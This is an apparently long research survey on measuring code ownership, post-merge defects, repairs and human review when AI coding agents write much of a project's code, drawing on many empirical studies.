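The original algorithm takes its scores from a formula called degree of authorship, which gives credit for creating a file and for each commit to it, and reduces the score when other people change the file. Cury and Avelino replaced this with their own degree of expertise, because it counts lines and so lets them subtract the AI's contribution. With rounded coefficients, a developer's score for a file is:

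$$5.282 + 0.232\ln(1+A) + 0.362F - 0.288\ln(S) - 0.194\ln(1+D)$$

Here *A* is the number of lines the developer has added, *F* is 1 if they created the file and 0 otherwise, *S* is the file's size in lines, and *D* is the number of days since their last commit to it.

Suppose Ana created a 400-line file, has added 300 lines to it and last changed it 30 days ago. Her score is 4.58. If an AI wrote 39% of those lines and she loses credit for them, her score drops only to 4.46, because the formula uses the logarithm of the line count. If the AI wrote all 300 lines, she still scores 3.25, because she created the file and changed it recently. The median score in Cury and Avelino's data was 2.79, so Ana's expertise would still be rated above the median even though she wrote none of the file.

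The 39% comes from their search of GitHub for source files that linked to a shared ChatGPT conversation. They compared the code in each conversation with the lines committed alongside the link. Where they found matching lines, the average copy rate was 39%. They then took 24 well-known projects, randomly picked between 10% and 50% of each developer's files, and removed 39% of the lines that developer had added to those files.

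Individual scores changed little, with a median drop of 0.118 when half the files were affected, but the truck factor changed in 87 of 120 simulations. In 86 of those it fell, by a median of two developers. With half the files affected, it fell from 604 to 564 for Linux and from 18 to 16 for Visual Studio Code, but stayed at 2 for the web framework Vue.

The simulation tests how sensitive the formula is, not what people know. Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from copied code and gave them no credit for it, so a lower truck factor was close to inevitable. The copy rate also came mainly from tiny projects, typically with one contributor. But even the simulation's most extreme setting removed only about a fifth of the lines, a far smaller share than agents now write in some projects.

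A team that runs the algorithm today usually subtracts nothing, so the result depends on the commit labels. If the agent's work appears under the names of the people who prompted it, the project seems to have many experts and the truck factor may rise. If the agent has its own account and is the only expert on most files, the truck factor is one, and the departure in question is the team cancelling its subscription to the agent. If the script ignores the agent, files that only the agent has touched have no expert, and the truck factor is zero once they make up more than half of the files.

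### Does authorship still indicate understanding?

Wheeler, an independent researcher, argues that finding the agent's lines and subtracting them, as the simulation did, cannot repair the truck factor and related measures. These measures all rest on the inference that people understand the code they wrote. This inference used to be reasonable, because writing code by hand forced people to form what the computer scientist Peter Naur called a theory of the program, meaning a working idea of how it behaves, why it has that shape and how to change it safely.

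A person can merge an agent's change without understanding it. The person named on the commit may have studied the change, skimmed it or not read it at all, and the commit history looks the same in each case. Wheeler argues that giving less weight to agent-marked lines or hasty merges doesn't help, because the history doesn't record who understood what. Wheeler's claim is only that authorship no longer shows whether people understand the code, not that they understand agent-written code badly. Any replacement measure would have to test understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict how the system will behave or to find where a change should go.

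The weakest part of Wheeler's argument is the step from "may not understand" to "no longer correlated". Authors have always been able to commit code they didn't understand, as Wheeler accepts in the case of pasted snippets. Authorship was a useful measure because authors were more likely than other people to understand their code. It would become worthless only if the person who prompted and merged a change were no more likely to understand it than a colleague who had never seen it. That seems unlikely where people steer the agent over several rounds, as they did for most changes at Google DeepMind. Wheeler's supporting evidence is about productivity, activity data and code quality, and Wheeler says that none of it directly measures the link between authorship and understanding.

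Some of the rejected repairs also add information that was never in the authorship record, such as how long a reviewer spent on a change and what they asked about it. Wheeler even cites a study by Fritz and colleagues in which developers' interactions with code revealed knowledge that their authorship did not.

The author's understanding may also matter less than Wheeler supposes. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with 151 professional developers, in which some wrote code with or without AI assistance and others later extended it without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code were about as fast as those who extended code written without AI, and the quality of their work was similar. This suggests that AI-assisted code isn't unusually hard for a stranger to pick up. But both groups were strangers to the code they extended, so the experiment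 did not test what a team loses when even the original author can't explain it.

Wheeler expects that in systems written largely by AI, a healthy truck factor will not predict how well a team resolves incidents, but a measure of actual understanding will. Testing this could settle the matter, but Wheeler says nobody can do so yet because no such measure exists for a whole system and team. Even without such a measure, a company with incident records could test the first half of the prediction by checking whether the truck factor predicts resolution times as well in its agent-heavy systems as in its older ones. It would first have to establish that the truck factor predicted them in the older systems, and Wheeler cites no study showing that it did.

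### Human contributors after agents arrive

The invented module's score depends heavily on its 25 newcomers, so it matters whether agents really bring in such people. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) followed 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how projects changed after adopting an agent with how projects that had not adopted one changed over the same period.

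Adoption had no significant effect on the number of human contributors. The human share of participation fell slightly as AI-generated pull requests accumulated, and the newcomers' share fell by 3.7 percentage points, starting immediately after adoption. Review depth rose by 5.3%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as work moving from writing code to reviewing it.

Some of the dilution of human contributions is arithmetic. If the same people keep contributing and an agent adds many more pull requests, the human share has to fall. The decline for newcomers is also a decline in share, although it sounds more worrying. In *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked at the inflow of newcomers instead. Across 603 projects that had adopted an agent, they found no significant fall compared with similar projects that had not, and newcomers were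 as likely to stay as before. Both findings can be true if about as many newcomers arrive as before but account for less of the activity.

*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) found that participation rose substantially in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running AI models. But the study has no comparison group, and interest in such software was growing anyway.

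The stable head count is the more useful result for ownership measures because the total number of contributors was the most consistent predictor in the older studies. It suggests that agents haven't brought many new people into the average project, but they could still have brought existing contributors into modules those people used to avoid. If minor contributors are counted separately for each module, a project with 30 developers can gain hundreds of them without anyone joining. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report ownership by module.

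### Which explanations carry over

The older studies left open three main explanations for the link between the number of contributors and defects: contributors don't know the code, they coordinate poorly, or the code is already troubled, which leads to both more contributors and more defects. Each explanation has different implications when the author is an agent.

An occasional human contributor may break something because they have read only the part they changed. An agent can search the whole repository before it edits anything, which should prevent some of these mistakes. But it can't find knowledge nobody wrote down, such as why an online shop's postcode check is so strict. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers use an agent in Cursor. The main obstacle was the agent's lack of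 such tacit knowledge.

A bigger difference is that an agent without memory gains no experience from its earlier commits beyond what they left in the repository. Rahman and Devanbu found that developers introduced fewer defects into files they had worked on before, but an agent can have a 70% share of the module and still approach it as a newcomer every time. If each of its 70 commits came from a separate session and each session counted as an author, the module would have 74 minor contributors and a top owner with 12%. Those figures are probably closer to how much the agent has learned from working on the module, but they don't account for how much it can read in a few minutes.

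Teams can write down some of what a long-serving developer would remember. Many projects keep instruction files for agents, and *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a shared file that passed decisions from one agent to the next. The post also cites a survey of agents that update their own memory. Past commits would matter more for such agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) linked committed AI configuration files to a smaller decline in code quality after projects adopted agents. It compared 273 projects that had such files with 236 that didn't. The projects with files were also more popular and more active, so good engineering habits may account for some of the difference.

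If reading the whole repository makes up for inexperience, agents should cope better than people as projects grow. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that review comments became more common in larger repositories for both agent and human pull requests. The rise was slightly steeper for agents, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for the agent and the month. Comments are an indirect sign of trouble, so this is only weak evidence against an advantage for agents.

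The coordination explanation carries over more directly. Two people can ask the same agent for incompatible changes on the same afternoon. Each session can read the merged code, but unless someone connects the sessions, neither can read the other person's plan or a change still on their machine. Recording both changes under the agent's name therefore hides a coordination problem, and the number of people prompting the agent is a better measure of it. Crediting the prompters may be a poor guide to who understands the module, but it does show that 31 people have been making decisions about it.

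Most of these decisions seem to involve one person at a time. In an analysis of 25,264 agent pull requests reported by LeadDev, a trade publication, only one in eight workflows involved several people. With fewer people involved, each change needs less discussion, but fewer colleagues hear about it. Coordination between agents is harder to judge because it is largely unmeasured. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) points out that evaluations usually report whether a team of agents finished the task and what it cost. It proposes also tracking the messages agents send and the files they read and write.

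**Troubled code.** This explanation applies to both human and agent code, but it may be harder to test with agents because people choose which tasks to give them. Khosravani and Mockus found bug-fix keywords in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. If people mostly use an agent for repairs, its share will be highest in modules that were already faulty.

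The pattern reverses in pull requests, where agents do more feature work than people do. Devin alone shows both patterns. New features made up 45% of its classifiable pull requests but only 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A correlation between an agent's share of a module and its defects could therefore be positive or negative depending on whether the researcher uses commits or pull requests. Researchers can avoid having to define ownership by directly counting what goes wrong after a merge, such as the follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced in *Who Finishes the Job?*, but they still have to account for the kind of work each agent was given.

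## How agent-written code fares after merging, and who repairs it

The most direct test of agent-written code is whether it needs repair after merging. Studies published in 2026 counted repairs in several ways and reached conflicting results. Agents' changes seem to need somewhat more bug fixing than people's, but the difference is small in absolute terms and depends on the agent and the method of counting. Nearly all the evidence is about agents from 2025.

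### Follow-up fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes, which are pull requests that correct a fault from an earlier merged one. They started with 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from popular repositories in the AIDev collection. A later pull request was a candidate if it merged into the same repository within 30 days, had the label "fix" in the dataset and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored overlap in changelogs, generated files and the like, because nearly every change touches them.

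Sharing a file is weak evidence that one change repairs another. Two of the researchers therefore read 50 candidate pairs, judged whether the later pull request fixed the specific change in the earlier one, and agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then applied the same test to the other 4,716 pairs, and a check of a new sample found that 54 of the 60 fixes it had identified were real. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of later data, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one.

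The researchers compared agent and human merges, with the same cutoff of 28 June 2025 for both groups. A verified fix followed 3.68% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of human merges (95 of 4,063), a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Because agents might be more common in buggy repositories, the researchers also compared the two groups within each of the 218 repositories that had both, and combined the results. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so the true increase could be slight, or the odds could be more than double.

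The researchers' search for fixes may have exaggerated the gap. They searched only the pull requests in their two groups, and the human group is a sample of the human pull requests in these repositories. People opened most of the fixes to human merges, and agents opened most of the fixes to agent merges. A pull request missing from the human sample is therefore more likely to have fixed human code than agent code.

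The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size of a change or the kind of task. Agents' pull requests contain more feature work, which probably leaves more to fix than documentation edits do. A high number of commits before the merge was one warning sign. Among agent pull requests in the same repository, after adjusting for the number of files changed, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix.

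### Reverts and the commits before a bug fix

A revert undoes a change instead of repairing it. In their census of the World of Code archive, as of October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found reverts for 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had a higher revert rate than people, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%. They suggest that this is because people often use OpenHands in new projects, where they try things out and discard them.

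The census doesn't contradict the study of follow-up fixes, because the two cover mostly different work. Few of the agent pull requests in that study came from Claude Code and none came from Aider or OpenHands, and Claude Code's commits in the census lean towards bug fixes. Counting reverts also misses faulty changes that somebody patches instead.

Khosravani and Mockus also tested whether agents' commits tend to come just before bug fixes. For each human bug-fix commit, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided each agent's share of these preceding commits by its share of all commits in the project. A ratio below 1 means the agent's commits preceded fixes less often than its share of all commits would predict. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. Khosravani and Mockus treat this as evidence against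 the idea that agents introduce more defects than people.

The previous commit to a file need not have caused the fault, so they compared the test with a more precise method that traces the repaired lines to the commit that last changed them. In 357 cases, the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether the faulty commit came from an agent or a person. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because two methods that attribute nearly every fault to a person will almost always agree, and these attributed the fault to an agent in only 2.0% and 1.1% of cases.

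A bigger weakness is that the test counts only fixes made by people. If agents write most of the fixes to their own code, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, the test misses most of the faults in that code. Agents may also work mainly in files that people rarely touch afterwards, which would lower the ratio regardless of the code's quality.

### Five agents compared

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) argues that treating AI-generated code as a single category hides the differences that matter most to maintainers. The study followed 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, each for 90 days. A revert followed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

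The human rate is around ten times the one in the census, partly because Kraishan's measure is much broader. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and flagged any later commit to that file with a revert-style message. Such a commit may have undone someone else's change, so pull requests that touch busy files get more flags.

Codex's low revert rate may therefore be partly due to repositories with little activity. The revert comparison used 17,756 Codex pull requests, but the 810 repositories that supplied the human pull requests had only 9,750 agent pull requests in total. At least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests must have come from repositories with no human pull requests in the comparison.

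Codex had the fewest reverts in another study but the most verified follow-up fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, at 5.5% of merges compared with 3.7% for Devin. Perhaps Codex's users tend to correct a fault with another quick pull request, while Devin's users more often revert the change.

Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median, 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Much of this gap comes from pull request size. The median was 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for people, so two or three later commits would produce roughly these scores for both. Without the division by size, Claude Code's files had only negligibly fewer later commits than people's.

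### How long agent-written lines last

Most later changes to code are neither reverts nor fixes. Survival studies count every kind of change by following added code until somebody changes or deletes it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) did this for lines added in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They report hazard ratios, where a ratio of 1.5 means that an agent-written line is 50% more likely to change at any given moment than a human-written one.

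For changes of all kinds, the agent-to-human ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. For corrective changes alone it was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12), mostly because of bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. A scanning tool also flagged 1.51 times as many high-severity security weaknesses per line in agent-written source code as in human-written source code. Results varied widely between projects, and agent-written code tended to change sooner in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

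Xia and Miller also found that when the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar when they counted only people's commits. This doesn't necessarily mean that people had more to repair. If agents take over the new features, fixes will make up a larger share of the work people still do, even if the number of fixes stays the same.

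Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that agents' code was less stable than people's. They sampled 1,560 commits for each of five agents and for people, all from pull requests opened between June and August 2025 and later merged. After three days, one week and three weeks, all the lines added in a commit were more likely to still be in place if a person had written it, though the differences were small.

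Commit size probably explains part of this result. A commit that adds 400 lines is more likely to lose one than a commit that adds 40, and most of the agents made larger changes than people did. Popescu and colleagues also usually measured from the first commit in a pull request, before any review, so some of the changes they counted may be revisions that a reviewer requested before the merge.

### How the method affects the result

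*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, November 2026) tested how much such choices can change the results. The study followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests merged before August 2025 until the end of that year. It ran 88 versions of the survival analysis, varying nine choices, including how to follow a line that moves and whether to count lines, blocks of lines or whole pull requests.

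Whether Devin's code seemed to last longer than human code depended on how the analysis weighted it. One Devin pull request contained 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the main analysis, and few of them ever changed. When every line counted equally, Devin's code seemed to last slightly longer than human code (a hazard ratio of 0.90). It seemed to change sooner than human code when every pull request counted equally (1.19), and sooner still when every block of added lines counted equally (1.56). Only the last difference was statistically significant.

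The statistical significance of a result depends on how researchers treat lines from the same repository. One reformatting commit can change thousands of lines at once, so those lines aren't independent. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when they treated lines as independent. When they allowed for lines in a repository changing together, only 3 comparisons were significant, about what chance would produce. Comparisons within repositories showed no difference, but only 31 repositories had both Devin and human code, so the analysis could have missed any difference smaller than threefold.

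The result for the other four agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) was more consistent. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and changed significantly sooner in only one. Copilot accounted for most of this. At any given moment, its lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories.

The reason for a change is also hard to measure. Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes on their own data. They got a hazard ratio of 0.68 when they identified corrective changes by keywords in the commit message and 1.37 when they used language models, but neither figure was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's own classifier, which combined rules with a language model, agreed closely with a person on 100 commits. Xia and Miller's finding of more bug fixes is still plausible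 and fits the result for follow-up fixes, but nobody has yet reproduced it on other data.

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Data | What it counts | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | December 2024 to June 2025 | Pull requests with a verified fix within 30 days | More fixes |
| Khosravani and Mockus | To October 2025 | Reverted commits | Fewer for Claude Code and Aider, more for OpenHands |
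| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025, plus 90 days | Pull requests with a later revert in their most-changed file | Fewer for Codex, more for Devin |
| Popescu and colleagues | June to August 2025 | Commits that keep all their lines for up to three weeks | Slightly fewer |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Lines changed, by purpose | Similar overall, more bug fixes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Merged before August 2025, followed to December | Lines, blocks or pull requests changed | Copilot's code lasts longer, Devin's result is unclear |

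The length of the observation window matters because faults tend to surface early. In both groups studied by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. Over several months, new features, restyling and deleted files account for much more of the change, so a survival study can find no overall difference even if one group needed more repairs at the start.

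The human comparison group in every study probably contains some unmarked agent work, which would make any real difference harder to detect. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of their human pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship.

None of these studies assigned tasks at random, either. If developers keep the difficult work for themselves, agents' code will look better than it would if both did the same tasks. Comparing code within a repository doesn't remove this bias.

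Of the survival and repair results here, only Xia and Miller's include data from 2026. They pooled all the agents and all thirteen months, so their figures can't show whether newer models need fewer repairs.

### Who does the repairs

In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study of merged agent-written code, the agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes. People opened 27.4%, and another agent or a bot opened 3.0%. Agents also seem to have written most of the code in the fixes they opened. Excluding Codex, which rarely signs its commits, an average of 87.4% of the commits in those pull requests had an agent's mark. The researchers conclude that agents largely finish their own work.

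The study records who produced each fix, but not who took responsibility for it. Suppose a customer complains that an online shop's new postcode check, written by Codex, rejects a valid address. A developer reads the complaint, works out which change caused it and tells Codex to correct the function. The fix arrives as a Codex pull request, so the study credits it to the same agent, even though the developer traced the fault and decided to have it repaired.

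This way of working is common. Popescu and colleagues note that Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves it. About half of Copilot's pull requests link to an issue, because assigning an issue is one of the main ways people give Copilot work. The 69.6% therefore doesn't show that agents notice their own faults, let alone that they could be held accountable for them.

"The same agent" means the same product, not necessarily the same session or model. The figure for people is also broad: they opened 89.1% of the fixes to human merges, but that includes people who repaired a colleague's code. Earlier studies that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found that individual developers fixed only about half of their own defects.

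The study probably undercounts people's fixes to agent code as well. Its human pull requests stop on 28 June 2025, while the agents' continue until 30 July, so it could count an agent's fix from July but not a person's. This may help explain why Copilot appears to have opened 95% of the fixes to its own merges, since all of those merges came late in the period.

People did most of the later work on agent-written code in studies that counted all changes, not only fixes. Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed agent-generated files for up to six months and found that people did about 83% of the maintenance and agents did 17%. The files changed less often and by smaller amounts than human-written ones. Updates to them most often extended a feature, while bug fixes and documentation were more common for human-written files.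 Sawada and colleagues caution that the agents' files may have changed little because few people used them, or because developers found them hard to understand. The same caution applies to every study that treats long survival as a sign of good code.

Rahman and colleagues got a similar figure by counting the commits that first changed an agent-written line. People made 87.7% of them, or 83.7% after the researchers allowed for co-author lines that named an agent. People's true share is probably lower, because Codex usually commits under the developer's name. When an agent changed agent-written code, it was nearly always the same agent that had written the code.

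Rahman and colleagues also examined 20 commits in which Devin had changed its own code. Fourteen were part of the original job. They continued the same task or started the next in a series of similar tasks, usually for the same requester. In a matching sample for Copilot, six were part of the original job and the rest were later maintenance. Some commits that look like an agent maintaining its own code are therefore parts of one job that a person spread over several pull requests.

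Agents had a larger role in Xia and Miller's data, where they made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines and people made the rest. Those projects all used agents steadily, and the data run to May 2026, so agents may be taking over more of the repairs as adoption grows. The higher share could also reflect the choice of projects.

If agents take over the repairs, teams could lose one way of recovering when a code's author leaves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Rigby and colleagues in which experienced insiders adopted code that departing developers had abandoned. They could do so because they had gained experience while the original owner was still active. When an agent writes a change and then fixes it, the team may have no such insider. A developer who diagnoses the fault before handing it to the agent probably still learns something about the code, but one who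 only forwards the error message may not.

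## How much human review agent-written code gets

When agents both write and repair a module, reviewing is one of the few ways people can still get to know it. Reviewers can also question a change, ask for a different design or refuse it, which gives them some of the control authors used to have. This only helps if someone reviews the code. In one large study, the share of merged agent-written pull requests without a comment from a second person was under 2% in one group and 87% in another. Much of that gap probably comes from whom the researchers counted as the author.

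### Reviewing as ownership

The authorship measures in the Windows study give no credit for reviewing. A senior developer who checks most of the changes to a module but writes few of them counts as a minor contributor. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, therefore proposed a second measure, review ownership, which is a developer's share of the reviewing done on changes to a module. For developer *D* and module *M*, it is

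$$\text{RSO}(D,M)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{r(D,M)}p(D,k)}{C(M)}$$

Here *C(M)* is the number of changes to the module, *r(D,M)* is the number of those changes that *D* helped review, and *p(D,k)* is *D*'s share of the review of change *k*. In the simpler version, everyone who took part in a review gets an equal share, while in the other, shares depend on how many comments each person wrote.

Suppose a module had 40 changes in the six months before a release. Dana wrote one of them, so her authorship ownership is 2.5%. She reviewed eight others alone and twelve with one colleague. Her review ownership is (8 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 40, or 35%. With a 5% threshold for both measures, Dana is a minor author but a major reviewer.

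Thongtanunam and colleagues calculated both measures for six releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. They kept only the modules in which every change had gone through review. Between 67% and 86% of the people who contributed to a module had reviewed changes to it without writing any. About half of these reviewers in Qt, and about a fifth in OpenStack, were senior enough to be on the project's list of core developers. Core developers had written none of the changes in about half of the Qt modules, but they had reviewed changes in at least 92% of them.

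The new measure also changed the status of many people the authorship studies would have treated as marginal, because between 13% and 58% of minor authors were major reviewers. The higher figures all came from Qt.

Modules were more likely to have a defect after release if a larger proportion of their contributors had written little and reviewed little. This held in five of the six releases after the researchers controlled for module size, the amount of code changed and how widely the changes were spread across files. The top author's share was not a significant predictor in any release where they tested it.

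This result is hard to separate from the number of contributors, which was the most consistent predictor in the authorship studies. The proportion of people below 5% on both measures correlated so strongly with the total number of contributors that Thongtanunam and colleagues had to drop the total from their models. In four of the releases, modules with a higher proportion of minor authors who were major reviewers were less likely to have defects, but that proportion also correlated with the total.

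### Weak review and defects

Some of the same researchers had already studied whether careless reviewing leads to more defects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) first examined coverage, the proportion of a component's changes that were reviewed. Components with higher coverage had significantly fewer post-release defects in only two of the four releases they tested, and many components with complete coverage still had defects.

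They then took only the components with complete coverage and looked for signs that people had not taken the reviews seriously. They measured the proportions of changes that only the author had approved, that reviewers had approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and that nobody else on the team had commented on. Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. The proportion of self-approved changes was significant in one Qt release, and the proportion of hastily reviewed changes was significant in the other. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five additional defects (with fractions rounded up) in a typical component if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes.

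A longer version of the study by McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, also linked defects to reviewers' lack of expertise in the code. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) cites a study by Bavota and Russo in which changes with fewer review participants were more likely to need a bug fix later. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites evidence that defects were more likely when reviewers were less familiar with the project.

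However, a later study did not support the 2014 result. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues reanalysed the original Qt data and also applied the method to Google's Chrome browser. The review measures that seemed to matter changed from release to release, and depended on which overlapping measures the researchers had removed first. Without any review measures, the model still explained 61% of the variation in defects in one Qt release, down from 62%, and 64% in the other, down from 66%. Size, earlier defects and authorship were more reliable predictors. Undiscussed changes tended to be in files with many earlier defects, which may be why they seemed to predict later ones. McIntosh, whom the researchers consulted, agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

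This doesn't mean that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, and more than 95% of the Qt commits had one, so the data include little unreviewed code. They can't show what happens when a project stops reviewing much of its code, which is the more relevant question for agent-written code.

### Merged without outside feedback

The most striking review figures come from Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*. They took agent pull requests from the AIDev collection and added 174,567 human ones from the same repositories and months. They grouped the people who opened them by how much of the existing code `git blame` credited to them. Then they counted the merged pull requests that had no comment or review from anyone except bots and the person who had opened them. The percentages below follow from their counts:

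| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No outside human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| Person with an agent, top half of code owners | 4,953 | 61% |
| Person with an agent, lower half of code owners | 692 | 58% |
| Person with an agent, no prior ownership | 13,618 | 87% |
| Person without an agent, top half of code owners | 54,261 | 15% |
| Person without an agent, lower half of code owners | 5,385 | 23% |
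| Person without an agent, no prior ownership | 80,396 | 23% |

Of the 13,618 agent-assisted pull requests from people without prior ownership, 11,817 (87%) had no explicit review. The abstract gives this figure as approximately 80%, but that is the rate for all three ownership groups together (79%).

Many of these apparent newcomers were probably insiders, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that projects were accepting agent-written code from strangers almost without comment. On GitHub, outsiders need someone with permission to merge their pull requests, yet these merged after an average of about four hours, compared with nearly four days for human ones from people without prior ownership. Projects also accepted them more often than agent-assisted work from established owners (85% compared with 73%). Among human pull requests, people without ownership had a lower acceptance rate than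 the top owners (78% compared with 90%). It would be odd for maintainers to trust strangers more than core developers only when an agent was involved.

The method could easily have misclassified insiders. Gao and colleagues measured ownership only once, just before the repository's first agent-assisted pull request, so a developer who joined the next day and worked on the project for months still counted as having no ownership. They also did not combine accounts belonging to the same person, so a maintainer could appear as a major owner under one username and a newcomer under another. Only 1,797 people opened all the agent-assisted pull requests, an average of about 13 each, so misclassifying a few very active people could change the result considerably.

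Some of the gap between agent and human pull requests may also come from differences in the projects and tasks. A solo maintainer has nobody to ask for a review. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may mainly use agents for easy jobs, which need less discussion, but they did not compare the tasks.

The figure for bot accounts is so low partly because of how the study defines outside feedback. If a developer assigns the postcode bug to Copilot, Copilot opens the pull request from its own account, so the developer's comments count as outside feedback. If the developer uses Codex instead and the pull request appears under the developer's name, the same comments don't count. Some products also leave the final approval to a person, which makes a human response to a bot's pull request more likely. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence that a second person reviewed the code.

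### Whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer

Whether to count this person as a reviewer can reverse the comparison between agents and humans. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull requests of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026, all of which had both agent and human ones. For each project, they worked out what share of the merged pull requests had each pattern of human review, and then averaged across projects:

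| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Independent human reviewers checked 65.5% of agent pull requests, compared with 48% of human ones, if the agent counts as the author and the person who ran it as an independent reviewer. The agents' figure falls to 25.4% if that person counts as the author and the agent as only a tool.

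The better figure to use depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who described a task and then read the agent's code for the first time may notice mistakes that a human author would miss in their own work. But if they misunderstood the task, they will probably accept code with the same misunderstanding. Their review also doesn't spread knowledge of the change to anyone else. For a team that wants at least two people to know each part of its code, 25.4% is the more useful figure.

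Review of agents' work has become much more common. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human pull requests. These figures are lower than those in the table because they cover a single month and because projects with many pull requests count for more. A change in the mix of agents or tasks could explain part of the fall.

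Independent review grew much less, because most of the increase came from people checking the work of agents they had run themselves. Reviews also remained short. The median agent pull request merged within two to three hours in early 2026, up from about 20 minutes in May 2025, while the human median rose from about five hours to eight. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less over time. This is consistent with the growth in review if more pull requests have a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

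Older data from AIDev show less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, from repositories with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had been reviewed only by agents, so 84% had no recorded review by a person. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22%) had review comments.

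The 84% seems to depend more on the repository than on whether an agent or a person wrote the code. In repositories with pull requests from both, 69.9% of agents' pull requests and 69.2% of people's had no recorded human review. In the remaining repositories, which are mostly less popular, the agents' figure works out to about 90%. Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer can read and approve a change without commenting, and they counted such changes as unreviewed. Their figure of 69% for people's pull requests is far above the 20% that Gao and colleagues found. Duma and colleagues seem to have counted only review comments, while Gao and colleagues also included ordinary discussion.

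A third analysis of AIDev data, *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026), looked at how many people handled each pull request. LeadDev based its report that few agent workflows involve several people on this analysis. The paper reports that one person both reviewed the work and added commits in 78.9% of the 25,264 pull requests, although its count of 19,488 gives 77.1%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and nobody added commits.

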